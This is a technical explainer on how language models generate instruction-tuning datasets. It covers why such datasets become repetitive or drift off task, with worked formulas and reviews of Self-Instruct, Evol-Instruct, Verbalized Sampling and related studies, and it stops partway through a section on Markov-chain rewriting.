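# Task drift and diversity collapse in instruction datasets written by language models

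## How does a language model turn a few instructions into a training set?

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer, but it may just as well be more questions. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. This training raises the probability the model assigns to each response given its instruction. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), a study of programming models, gives "Write a function that sorts a list of strings by length" as a typical instruction, which the dataset pairs with code that does this.

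A useful training set holds thousands of these pairs, and people write them slowly because each one takes some creativity to think up a new task and some expertise to solve it. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) points out that people also tend to write the same popular tasks, so even an expensive human-written dataset can be narrow. Developers therefore often write a few seed instructions by hand and have a model, the generator, write the rest.

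The resulting set can become repetitive, which is called diversity collapse, or stop representing the task the developer wanted the model to learn, which is called task drift. Both problems are easier to understand after seeing how the two best-known generation methods work.

### Self-Instruct (2022)

Wang and colleagues wanted to tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on instructions that GPT-3 itself had written. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example, and put them in a pool. A program then repeated four steps.

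1. It drew eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and laid them out as a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The list broke off at "Task 9:" and GPT-3 continued it.
2. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task (one with a small fixed set of possible answers) or as something else.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an output for the instruction. It normally wrote the input first. For classification this gave lopsided data: when the task was to detect grammar errors, most of the invented sentences had none. For those tasks GPT-3 chose the answer first and then wrote an input to match.
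4. Filters removed bad material, and the surviving instructions joined the pool.

The most important filter concerns repetition. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual balanced form of the score is

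$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

The filter catches near-copies but misses paraphrases. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" share five words, "write a … about the sea", so they score 10/13, or 0.77. The filter rejects the second instruction even though it asks for a story instead of a poem. "Compose some verses on the ocean" makes the same request as the first instruction but shares only the word "the" with it, so it scores 0.17 and the filter accepts it.

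The other, cruder filters removed duplicate examples, instructions that were too short or too long, and instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", because GPT-3 could not handle tasks involving them.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples for about $600 in fees. To check how varied the instructions were, Wang and colleagues parsed each one for its main verb and that verb's object ("write" and "story", for example). The 20 most common verbs, each paired with its four most common objects, covered 14% of the set, which they took as a sign of diversity. But the parser found a verb and object in only about half of the instructions, so those 80 pairs account for more than a quarter of the instructions it could parse.

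To check quality, one of the paper's authors read 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one of its examples. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had an acceptable output. Only 54% were valid in every field. GPT-3 was evidently much better at writing tasks than at completing them. The audit was small and relied on a single reader, and a "valid" task here is one that makes sense, whether or not it suits a particular purpose.

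Training on this half-faulty data still improved GPT-3. On 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a language-processing benchmark, its ROUGE-L score, this time measured against reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The first version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had human-written training data, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggested that even wrong examples are mostly in the right format or partly right, and that this is enough to teach a model a good deal about following instructions.

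Their test of data size is more relevant to repetition. They tuned GPT-3 on random subsets of different sizes and had people rate the tuned models' responses to 252 new instructions like those users might give. Ratings improved with more data but almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off after a few hundred.

The other 36,000 instructions may have added so little because they mostly repeated what the first 16,000 had covered, or because faulty outputs limited the improvement. The second explanation has some support, because results improved by 10% when a stronger model rewrote the outputs for the same instructions. But nobody varied the diversity of the instructions while holding their number fixed, so the experiment cannot rule out the first. Wang and colleagues expected the method to help most with tasks that are common in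 the pretraining text, and to be brittle on unusual ones.

### Evol-Instruct (2023)

In early 2023, a group at Stanford ran a variant of Self-Instruct with a stronger OpenAI model and released about 52,000 instructions with responses as the training data for a model called Alpaca. The instructions were mostly simple. Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University used them as the starting point for another method, Evol-Instruct, described in *WizardLM* (2023). They objected that human-written data is expensive and that people struggle to write difficult instructions.

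Self-Instruct shows the generator several instructions and gets new ones back. Evol-Instruct gives it a single instruction to rewrite. The generator was ChatGPT, and there were six rewriting prompts. Five of them make an instruction harder, by

- adding a constraint, meaning an explicit requirement such as a length limit or an output format;
- deepening the question;
- replacing general concepts with specific ones;
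- requiring more steps of reasoning; or
- complicating the input, for example with a table or a piece of code.

The sixth prompt produces a brand-new instruction from the same domain, rarer than the original but of similar length and difficulty.

In an invented example, "Suggest a name for a bakery" might become "Suggest a name for a bakery that alludes to its town without naming it". A second rewrite could add "and justify the choice in two sentences". The hardening prompts tell the generator to add only 10 to 20 words at a time, so difficulty accumulates over several rounds. A hop is one such round, which takes the previous round's output as its input.

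In each hop, the program picked one of the six prompts for each instruction at random, with equal probability. Five of the prompts made the instruction harder, and the sixth, meant to add variety, replaced it with a new one. The researchers ran four hops, so close to half of the original instructions ((5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.48) would be made harder four times and never replaced.

Four elimination rules then removed failed rewrites. The program discarded a rewritten instruction if

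- ChatGPT judged that it added no information to the version before it;
- the response to it was short and contained the word "sorry", a sign that the generator could not answer;
- the response consisted only of punctuation and filler words; or
- it had copied phrases from the rewriting prompt itself, such as "rewritten prompt".

The process ended with about 250,000 instructions. If every rewrite had been kept, four rounds of rewriting would have brought the total, including the original 52,000, to about 260,000, so the rules seem to have removed few rewrites.

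None of the four rules compares an instruction with the rest of the set. The first compares it only with its immediate parent. If a thousand different instructions all gained the same request for a two-sentence justification, all of them would pass, because each would contain more than its parent. Self-Instruct, by contrast, checked new instructions against the whole pool, and people wrote six of the eight examples in every prompt, however long the loop had been running. In the fourth hop of Evol-Instruct, ChatGPT is rewriting text it has already rewritten three times, and the original text also came from a model.

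The rules also don't compare an instruction with the target task, which is the task or range of tasks that the fine-tuned model is meant to perform. This was reasonable for *WizardLM* because the goal was a general assistant, and almost any sensible request was suitable. Self-Instruct had no such check for the same reason. The omission matters when a developer uses the method for a narrower range of tasks.

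In the original experiments, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on 70,000 of the evolved instructions. They compared it with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that another group had tuned on about 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Human judges preferred the new model's response 41.3% of the time and Vicuna's 28.9%. They preferred ChatGPT's responses to the new model's overall, 40.8% to 28.0%, but preferred the new model's on the hardest instructions, 42.9% to 35.0%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's score on 17 of 29 skills. The conference version of the paper, by Xu and colleagues (2024), also reports that the model beat Alpaca in both human and automatic evaluations.

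These figures are decent evidence that harder instructions make a better general assistant, though the researchers built the test set themselves and included many hard instructions. They provide very little evidence about variety, because a training set can improve a model on average and still be more repetitive than it needed to be.

### Diversity collapse and task drift

In *TCIA*, a paper from the video-meeting company Zoom, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) name the two problems. Diversity collapse occurs when a generated instruction set loses variety as generation continues. Task drift occurs when generated instructions move away from the target task, including by adding irrelevant or artificial requirements. They found both in Evol-Instruct data within three hops, in an experiment described in a later section.

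A developer who wants a model that turns recipes into shopping lists might start with the seed instruction "Turn this recipe into a shopping list".

The set has collapsed if the generator returns "Sort the shopping list by supermarket aisle", "Group the shopping list by aisle" and a few hundred more like them, even though a user of the product might want any of these. If the generator moves on to "Write a history of this dish" and "Suggest a wine to go with it", the set isn't repetitive, but it has drifted.

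A milder kind of drift keeps the task but adds requirements that nobody would ask for, as in "Turn this recipe into a shopping list in which every item begins with a different letter".

Either failure can occur without the other, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| | On task | Off task |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied** | "List what to buy for six guests"; "Leave out the flour and eggs I already have"; "Give the quantities in grams" | "Write a history of this dish"; "Suggest a wine to go with it"; "Estimate the carbon footprint of the meal" |
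| **Narrow** | "Sort the list by aisle"; "Group the list by aisle"; "Put the list in aisle order" | "Write a history of this dish"; "Explain where this dish comes from"; "Describe the origins of this dish" |

A developer who measures only variety would score the top-right set highly, and one who checks only relevance would pass the bottom-left set. Variety and relevance are also separate from the kind of validity measured in the Self-Instruct audit. An instruction to write a history of the dish is valid, and the response to it may be excellent, even if the instruction is off task.

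Whether an instruction counts as drift depends on the target task. The same 10,000 instructions that make a bad dataset for the original task would make a good one for a general cooking assistant, because the instructions about history and wine would both be on task.

Diversity collapse can occur in a single dataset written by one model, before any training starts. It differs from model collapse, which is the degradation of successive models that each train on data generated by earlier ones, a problem addressed in work such as *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026). "Task drift" has another meaning in security research. *Get my drift?* (2024) defines it as a deployed model's deviation from its user's instruction because of text planted in a document or web page that it reads.

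### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To find repetition among 250,000 instructions, a developer needs an automatic measure of likeness, and ROUGE-L has the weakness that the two requests for sea poetry exposed. The common alternative compares meanings by way of embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that represents a text, and a neural network computes it in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard comparison between two embeddings *u* and *v*, cosine similarity:

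$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only direction counts. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Near-duplicate instructions score close to 1. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Compose some verses on the ocean" should have a high score, even though the only word they share is "the". Ma and colleagues measured diversity by subtracting the cosine similarity from 1.

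This kind of closeness may not capture what matters in an instruction. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, computed sentence embeddings in three ways and tested them on a range of language tasks. The cosine similarity between embeddings did not predict how they performed on those tasks. They concluded that cosine similarity reflects shallow commonalities, while the linguistic information is in weighted combinations of dimensions that cosine similarity does not capture. They took their embeddings from a language model's ordinary token vectors, and an embedding model trained to compare texts may do better. The worry is still practical, because "Summarise this in under 50 words" and "Summarise this in over 500 words" are about the same thing in nearly the same words but ask for opposite behaviour.

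### Generated instructions in 2025 and 2026

Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct are older methods, but their products are still in use. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026) trained on a mixture that included 51,760 examples from a cleaned copy of the Alpaca data. *Euston* (2026), a study of mathematical sycophancy, used Evol-Instruct as the baseline for a purpose-built generator, which performed better.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that using language models to write training data has gone from a niche technique to a core part of training. AI agents also do this. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents had to fine-tune small models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 wrote health questions and answers to train one of them.

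Large developers now rely less on the generating model for variety. For the financial part of the training data in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA turned 565 questions written by experts into templates and filled them with the companies of the S&P 500 and the fiscal years from 2019 to 2024. A model then paraphrased each question in up to three ways. Other models chose among candidate answers and discarded unanswerable questions, and a further step removed duplicates. This left 366,243 question-answer pairs, about 650 for each original question. Much of the variety comes from the list of companies and years, which cannot collapse, but there are still at most 565 kinds of question.

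The same report describes off-task data at industrial scale. NVIDIA generated about 20,000 requests for a coding agent from a list of 24 typical actions. The agent was going to work in an empty directory, but many of the requests assumed that code already existed there. A model acting as judge removed those requests, roughly a quarter of the total, which left about 15,000. The removed requests would presumably have made sense in some other setting.

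NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a related check. A pipeline rephrased science questions in several formats, and a model judge kept only the variants that preserved the original question's intent. This checks each rewrite directly for drift, which none of Evol-Instruct's four rules did.

*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another developer's model, says that the model's fine-tuning data came primarily from the Nemotron datasets, so any repetition or drift that NVIDIA's judges missed may well have carried over to that model too.

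## Why do generated instructions become repetitive?

Generated instruction sets become repetitive for three main reasons. First, the model puts most of its probability on a few ideas. Second, developers collect the instructions through hundreds or thousands of separate calls, and in each call the model has no access to what it wrote in the others. Third, many methods reuse generated instructions as examples in later prompts, so the model imitates whatever is already common.

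### Most of the probability goes to a few ideas

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different instructions. A dataset's variety depends on how the model spreads probability over ideas, where two instructions share an idea if they ask for the same thing, whatever their wording.

Suppose the generator produces idea *i* with probability $p_i$ on each call, and a developer makes *n* calls. All *n* calls miss the idea with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so it turns up at least once with probability $1-(1-p_i)^n$. Adding this up over all ideas gives the expected number of distinct ones:

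$$E[\text{distinct ideas}]=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

If a generator is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 ideas on each call, 1,000 calls will produce about 632 distinct ones. More than a third of the calls repeat an earlier idea, so some repetition doesn't mean the generator is faulty.

Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 ideas share 90% of the probability and the other 950 share the remaining 10%. Then 1,000 calls produce all 50 common ideas but only about 95 of the rare ones, or about 145 in total. The developer would need about 9,000 calls to reach 632 distinct ideas, and by then each common idea would have appeared about 160 times.

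Real models can be this lopsided. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it is asked for a city. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city.

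The same happens with less trivial requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. They found a river in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a weaver in 13.6%, and many less common comparisons. Some responses offered several metaphors, so these shares overlap. The results look more like one dominant idea than two. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers on other topics may vary more.

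The largest test of this kind used poetry. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination. They gave all 70,680 prompts to 16 models, which wrote more than 1.1 million poems. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral 3 models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The prompts didn't ask for titles, but 11 models titled a total of 1,219 poems "The Weight of Light".

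The models were capable of more varied rhymes, since each rhymed at least 3,794 different words somewhere in its output. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for between 31% and 50% of the rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems.

The comparison with human poems probably exaggerates the gap, because each model wrote about 50 times as many poems as the human collection holds. A larger collection picks up more rare rhyme pairs, so its "most common 1%" contains more pairs and covers a larger share of the rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton also counted words and rhymes rather than ideas. Still, the models returned to the same material across tens of thousands of different prompts on hundreds of subjects, so a developer can't expect much from varying the request alone.

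### Preference training makes the concentration worse

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to return a few high-probability outputs when many would be valid. One proposed cause is the way developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. After instruction tuning, they usually train the model on preferences, which means that raters compare responses and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

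Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. In simplified notation, their model of the reward for a response *y* to a given prompt is

$$R(y)=Q(y)+\alpha\log p_0(y)+\epsilon.$$

Here $Q(y)$ is the response's true quality, $p_0(y)$ is the probability the model assigned to it before preference training, and $\epsilon$ is noise that is the same for every response to the prompt. $\alpha$ measures the bias. If $\alpha$ is positive, a more typical response earns a higher reward than an equally good but less typical one.

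Preference training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard solution multiplies each original probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Substituting the biased reward gives the probability after training, $p_1(y)$:

$$p_1(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{Q(y)/\beta}.$$

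The last factor is the same for equally good responses, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities, and it is greater than 1 whenever the bias is positive. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and a response that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. In the invented generator above, an exponent of 2 would raise the share of the 50 common ideas from 90% to 99.9% and reduce the expected number of distinct ideas from 1,000 calls from 145 to about 51. This would happen even if no rater disliked the rare ideas, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help.

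Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model measured typicality. In four other preference datasets, one of which used judgements from GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred response was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

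The bias seems real, but its size is uncertain. Quality includes more than correctness, and a rater who prefers a familiar phrasing because it is easier to read isn't making a mistake. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

Instruction tuning also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, using 1 minus the average cosine similarity between poems. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary request for one poem at a time, the score was 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved diversity, and typicality bias in the ratings can explain only the drop after preference training.

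Other evidence is also mixed. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, review earlier studies in which different model families lost the most diversity at different training stages. In one of those studies, preference training reduced diversity in summarisation but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

Their own experiments measured how often two answers from the same model matched, and compared this with how often two people's answers matched. On survey questions, three of the four instruction-tuned models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems, the experiments scored how similar two programs were. The ratio of model to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' programs varied more than those of human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers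 moved both the more repetitive and the more varied models towards the human level.

Mode collapse in language models can therefore be corrected, but the correction in that case relied on a large supply of human-written examples. Developers generate instructions because they lack such a supply.

### Asking for several answers at once

An easier remedy is to change the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' Verbalized Sampling method, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke.

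The reasoning is that a sharpened model gives the most typical response to any request. It answers "Tell me a joke about coffee" with the most typical joke, and "Tell me five jokes about coffee" with the most typical list, which still has five different jokes. Asking for probabilities is supposed to go further and recover the spread of answers that the model learned in pretraining. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its figures came close to the frequency of each state's name in a large collection of web text.

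They also tested the method on training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition-style maths questions under each of several prompts, and Qwen3-32B wrote all the solutions. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on each set and tested them on three maths benchmarks. The averages were as follows.

| Request to the generator | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
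| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One question | 30.6% |
| Five questions | 34.3% |
| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five at a time with probabilities, in one continuing conversation | 37.5% |

The small models did worse on average after training on questions that the generator wrote one at a time. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 40.7% to 34.5%.

Most of the improvement over that method came from asking for five questions at once (3.7 points), and the probabilities added another 1.8. The experiment compared prompts without setting the level of diversity directly, so the better prompts may also have led to harder or clearer questions. It is good evidence that the choice of prompt matters, but weaker evidence that variety caused the improvement.

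Researchers disagree about whether the probabilities help at all. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities after the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. Some of the gap comes from the placement of the instruction, not the probabilities. The original prompt puts the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and moving the plain request there also reduced coverage. The safest conclusion is that a developer should ask for several different items per call and treat the probabilities as optional.

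### Why a higher temperature doesn't solve the problem

Temperature is the usual setting for making a model less predictable. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. If this were applied to whole responses, it would be the exact opposite of the sharpening in the formula above. But it is applied to one token at a time, and the tokens available at each step include many bad ones.

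Suppose a model is choosing the word that sets the subject of a new instruction. One common word has 90% of the probability, 100 other sensible words share 9%, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the common word falls to 23% and the other sensible words rise to 23%. But the nonsensical tokens rise to 54% because there are so many of them, and this is only one of what may be hundreds of steps in the text.

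Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this shape in real models. Partway through a text, they tried possible next tokens one by one, let the model finish each version in the most likely way, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Valid tokens were scattered far down the ranking, mixed with invalid ones. Raising the temperature shifted much of the probability to invalid tokens in the tail rather than to rare but valid ones, and the effect compounded over successive tokens.

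A moderate temperature that keeps the text coherent mostly affects choices between tokens with similar probabilities. Many of these are choices of wording, such as "Compose a tale" instead of "Write a story". A new idea often depends on choosing an unlikely token at a point where another token is much more probable.

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests and found that models converged on the same ideas in different words. At a temperature of 1.0, the average cosine similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. At a temperature of 2.0, with very unlikely tokens filtered out, 61.2% of response pairs still exceeded 0.8.

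These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because two responses can score high without sharing an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8 because they shared a topic and format. The original pairs scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the high scores.

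Temperature can still be useful alongside other methods. Zhang and colleagues generated poems at temperatures between 0.4 and 1.4, and got a better balance of quality and diversity with Verbalized Sampling than with ordinary requests. However, the providers of some models don't let users change the temperature.

### Separate calls share no memory

When a model writes 1,000 exam questions in separate requests, it generates each one without seeing the others, so it can repeat questions that a person would remember, at least roughly, having already written.

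Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests how much the lack of memory between calls matters. They collected 100 answers to each of 40 questions that had at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state". With separate calls, the models gave on average only 10% of the correct answers. They gave 51% when they could see their earlier answers in a continuing conversation, and 64% when they wrote lists of 20. Even without memory, 100 draws from 50 equally likely answers would cover about 87% of them, so the lack of memory reduces variety most when the probability is already concentrated on a few answers.

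Lingo and Chhajer studied the problem over a longer run in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini generate 200 batches of five items, with a new conversation for each batch. They did this for sustainable packaging concepts, creative writing prompts, and exam questions in biology and computer science.

They then checked how many items in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.85) of items in the first 50. The rate was 4% for packaging, 8.4% for writing prompts and 34% for exam questions (85 of 250).

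Lingo and Chhajer call this a progressive loss of diversity, which is a little misleading. With separate calls and an unchanged prompt, batch 200 comes from the same distribution as batch 1. As the dataset grows, a larger share of new items match something already in it, as the formula for distinct ideas predicts. The practical result is the same as if the model's output had narrowed, but the remedy has to give the generator, or a filter after it, information about what the dataset already contains.

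Their remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution, has three parts.

- **Self-rating.** The model estimates how likely another model would be to suggest the same idea, and the program discards ideas rated at 0.10 or more. "Smart water bottle", at 0.45, fails.
- **Memory.** The program stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects a new one if its cosine similarity to any of them exceeds 0.85.
- **Changing prompts.** Each new prompt lists the ten latest ideas, five from overcrowded areas, and the number of ideas in each category. It also applies one of four strategies in rotation: fill the rare categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or add an extreme condition such as "must cost nothing".

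To see which parts mattered, they ran different combinations on the packaging task. Besides near-duplicates, they reported a novelty score for each batch of *n* ideas:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-P_i)\times\min_j\left[1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right].$$

$P_i$ is the model's own rating of how obvious idea *i* is, and the second factor is the distance from the idea's embedding $e_i$ to the nearest idea already accepted. An idea must be both surprising and distant to score well. The table gives the last batch's score as a percentage of the first batch's, and the number of clusters (groups of neighbouring ideas) that an algorithm found in one run.

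| Method | Runs | Near-duplicates | Novelty retained | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls only | 3 | 5.6% | 20.4% | 2 |
| Self-rating | 2 | 3.2% | 22.4% | 14 |
| Self-rating and memory | 3 | 0% | 22.1% | 2 |
| All three parts | 3 | 0% | 23.6% | 18 |
| Memory | 1 | 0% | 26.1% | 9 |
| Changing prompts | 1 | 2.8% | 24.7% | 17 |
| Changing prompts and memory | 1 | 0% | 25.8% | 19 |

The 0% near-duplicate rates are much less impressive than they look, because the filter nearly guarantees them. The memory rejects any idea whose similarity to an accepted idea is above 0.85, and the near-duplicate measure counts pairs above the same threshold. Checking with a different embedding model avoids most of this circularity. The full method still scored 0% on that check, but plain separate calls scored only 0.8%, so there was little duplication to remove on the packaging task.

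The novelty results don't show a reliable difference between the full method and plain separate calls. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.50), and with only three runs of each, the researchers' test couldn't have reached significance however large the difference was. When they rechecked one run with a different embedding model, the order reversed, with plain calls retaining 32.7% of their novelty and the full method 28.7%.

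Cluster counts also depend on the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of five ideas per cluster, the full method produced 18, 18 and 17 clusters over three runs, which was more consistent than the 2, 14 and 17 from separate calls. But separate calls produced more clusters when the minimum was three, averaging 32.7 to the full method's 19.7.

The self-rating's contribution is also unclear. Changing prompts and memory worked at least as well without it, though in a single run. The model rated 852 of 1,000 ideas from the plain calls as too obvious to pass. Once the prompt asked for ideas rated below 0.10, at least 943 of 1,000 passed. The model may have become far more original, or it may have just written the numbers the prompt asked for. The ratings had almost no correlation with the separate embedding model's measure of how unusual the ideas were.

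The best evidence that the changing prompts help is the drop in the share of ideas the filters rejected, because rejections reflect what the model wrote before any clean-up. For exam questions, adding the changing prompts to the other two parts cut rejections from 15.5% to 8.1%. On the packaging task, rejections fell from 30.1% to 11.0% with a second model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 5.7% to 5.0% with GPT-5-mini. These are single runs, but they suggest that telling a model what it has already written helps most when it would otherwise repeat itself a lot.

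Lingo and Chhajer also trained small classifiers to predict each item's category. In a comparison using the largest categories of exam questions, the full method left only 54 training examples, and the classifier scored 12.7% on F1, a measure of accuracy. Separate calls produced 355 examples, and a classifier trained on them scored 83.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to the strict duplicate filter. When they relaxed its threshold to 0.90, the number of examples rose to 164 and the score to 44.9%.

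The filter can't be the whole explanation, since it let through 919 questions. The model also invents its own category labels (707 of them for 950 packaging ideas), and the researchers dropped categories with fewer than ten examples. They also tested each classifier on held-out items from its own dataset. If a third of the late questions nearly duplicate early ones, some test questions will be near-copies of training questions, which inflates the repetitive dataset's score. So the experiment shows that filtering can leave a developer short of data, but its scores can't be used to rank the datasets.

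None of these measures tests whether the ideas remain useful. The method deliberately adds conditions such as requiring packaging to cost nothing, which may be of no interest to a packaging company. Pushing a generator away from what it has already written can cause task drift if nothing keeps it near the target task.

### Generated instructions come back as examples

Many methods include the generator's earlier output in later prompts. But they present it as examples to imitate, which can make the dataset less diverse.

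Suppose 60% of the instructions in a pool ask for a summary, and each prompt shows the generator three instructions drawn at random from the pool. If the generator copies the type of one of the three at random, 60% of new instructions will ask for a summary, and the pool's share will stay the same on average. If it copies the majority type, 64.8% of new instructions will ask for a summary, because that is the chance that at least two of the three do. As these new instructions join the pool, later prompts contain more requests for summaries, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

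The generator's own biases also make instructions repetitive. If a model tends to write summary requests, even a balanced pool becomes unbalanced, because each batch moves it a little closer to what the model would have written without any examples. The imbalance then looks like part of the task, since another summary request is a reasonable continuation when six of the eight examples in a prompt are summary requests.

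Human-written seeds slow the process only if they keep appearing in the prompts. Self-Instruct reserved six of the eight example slots in each prompt for them. If it had drawn all eight examples at random from its final pool, only about one prompt in 38 would have contained a human-written task.

The evidence for this feedback is less direct than for the other two causes. The experiments on memory suggest that the instruction accompanying the old output matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues asked for another answer in the same conversation, variety rose. Dynamic Context Evolution lists recent ideas in its prompts with an instruction not to repeat them, and rejections fell. A developer who returns generated instructions to the prompt can therefore list them as ones to avoid, and take the examples to imitate from the human-written seeds.

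## Why do repeated rewrites move away from the intended task?

Evol-Instruct feeds each rewritten instruction back to the generator, so after the first rewrite the generator no longer sees the original. If one rewrite changes the subject, the next starts from the new subject, with nothing in the prompt to restore the old one. Small changes add up, and instructions that began as different tasks can end up alike. When prompts always ask for an extra requirement, unreasonable requirements also tend to stay once added.

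### A hop as a random step

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state, which here is the current text. If the model, prompt and sampling settings stay the same, text *i* has a fixed probability $P_{ij}$ of being rewritten as text *j*, regardless of which texts came before *i*.

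Evol-Instruct fits this description because it rewrites one instruction at a time and keeps no record of earlier versions. It picks one of six prompts at random, so its $P_{ij}$ is the average over the six. Self-Instruct doesn't fit, because its output depends on eight instructions drawn from a growing pool.

If the row vector $X_0$ gives the share of each instruction in the starting set, the expected shares after *n* hops are

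$$X_n=X_0P^n.$$

A recurrent set is a group of texts that a chain of rewrites never leaves once it enters, and whose members it keeps revisiting. It can be a single text that the model always returns unchanged, or two texts that it always rewrites into each other. Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, so real chains can usually leave such a set. A looser term is "attractor", which means a text or type of text that repeated rewriting tends towards and seldom leaves.

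Suppose a developer uses repeated rewrites to expand each of two seed tasks, "List the complaints in this review" and "Draft an agenda for this meeting", into a large set of instructions. At each rewrite, an instruction keeps its subject with probability 0.8. Otherwise it becomes a version of "Define key metrics for measuring success", and all later rewrites stay on that subject.

| Hops | Still on the seed's subject | On "key metrics" | Chance that an instruction from one set shares a subject with one from the other |
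|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% | 13% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | 24% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% | 80% |

After three rewrites, only 51% of the instructions are still on task, and the two sets increasingly overlap. Drift and repetition increase together here because the same change causes both.

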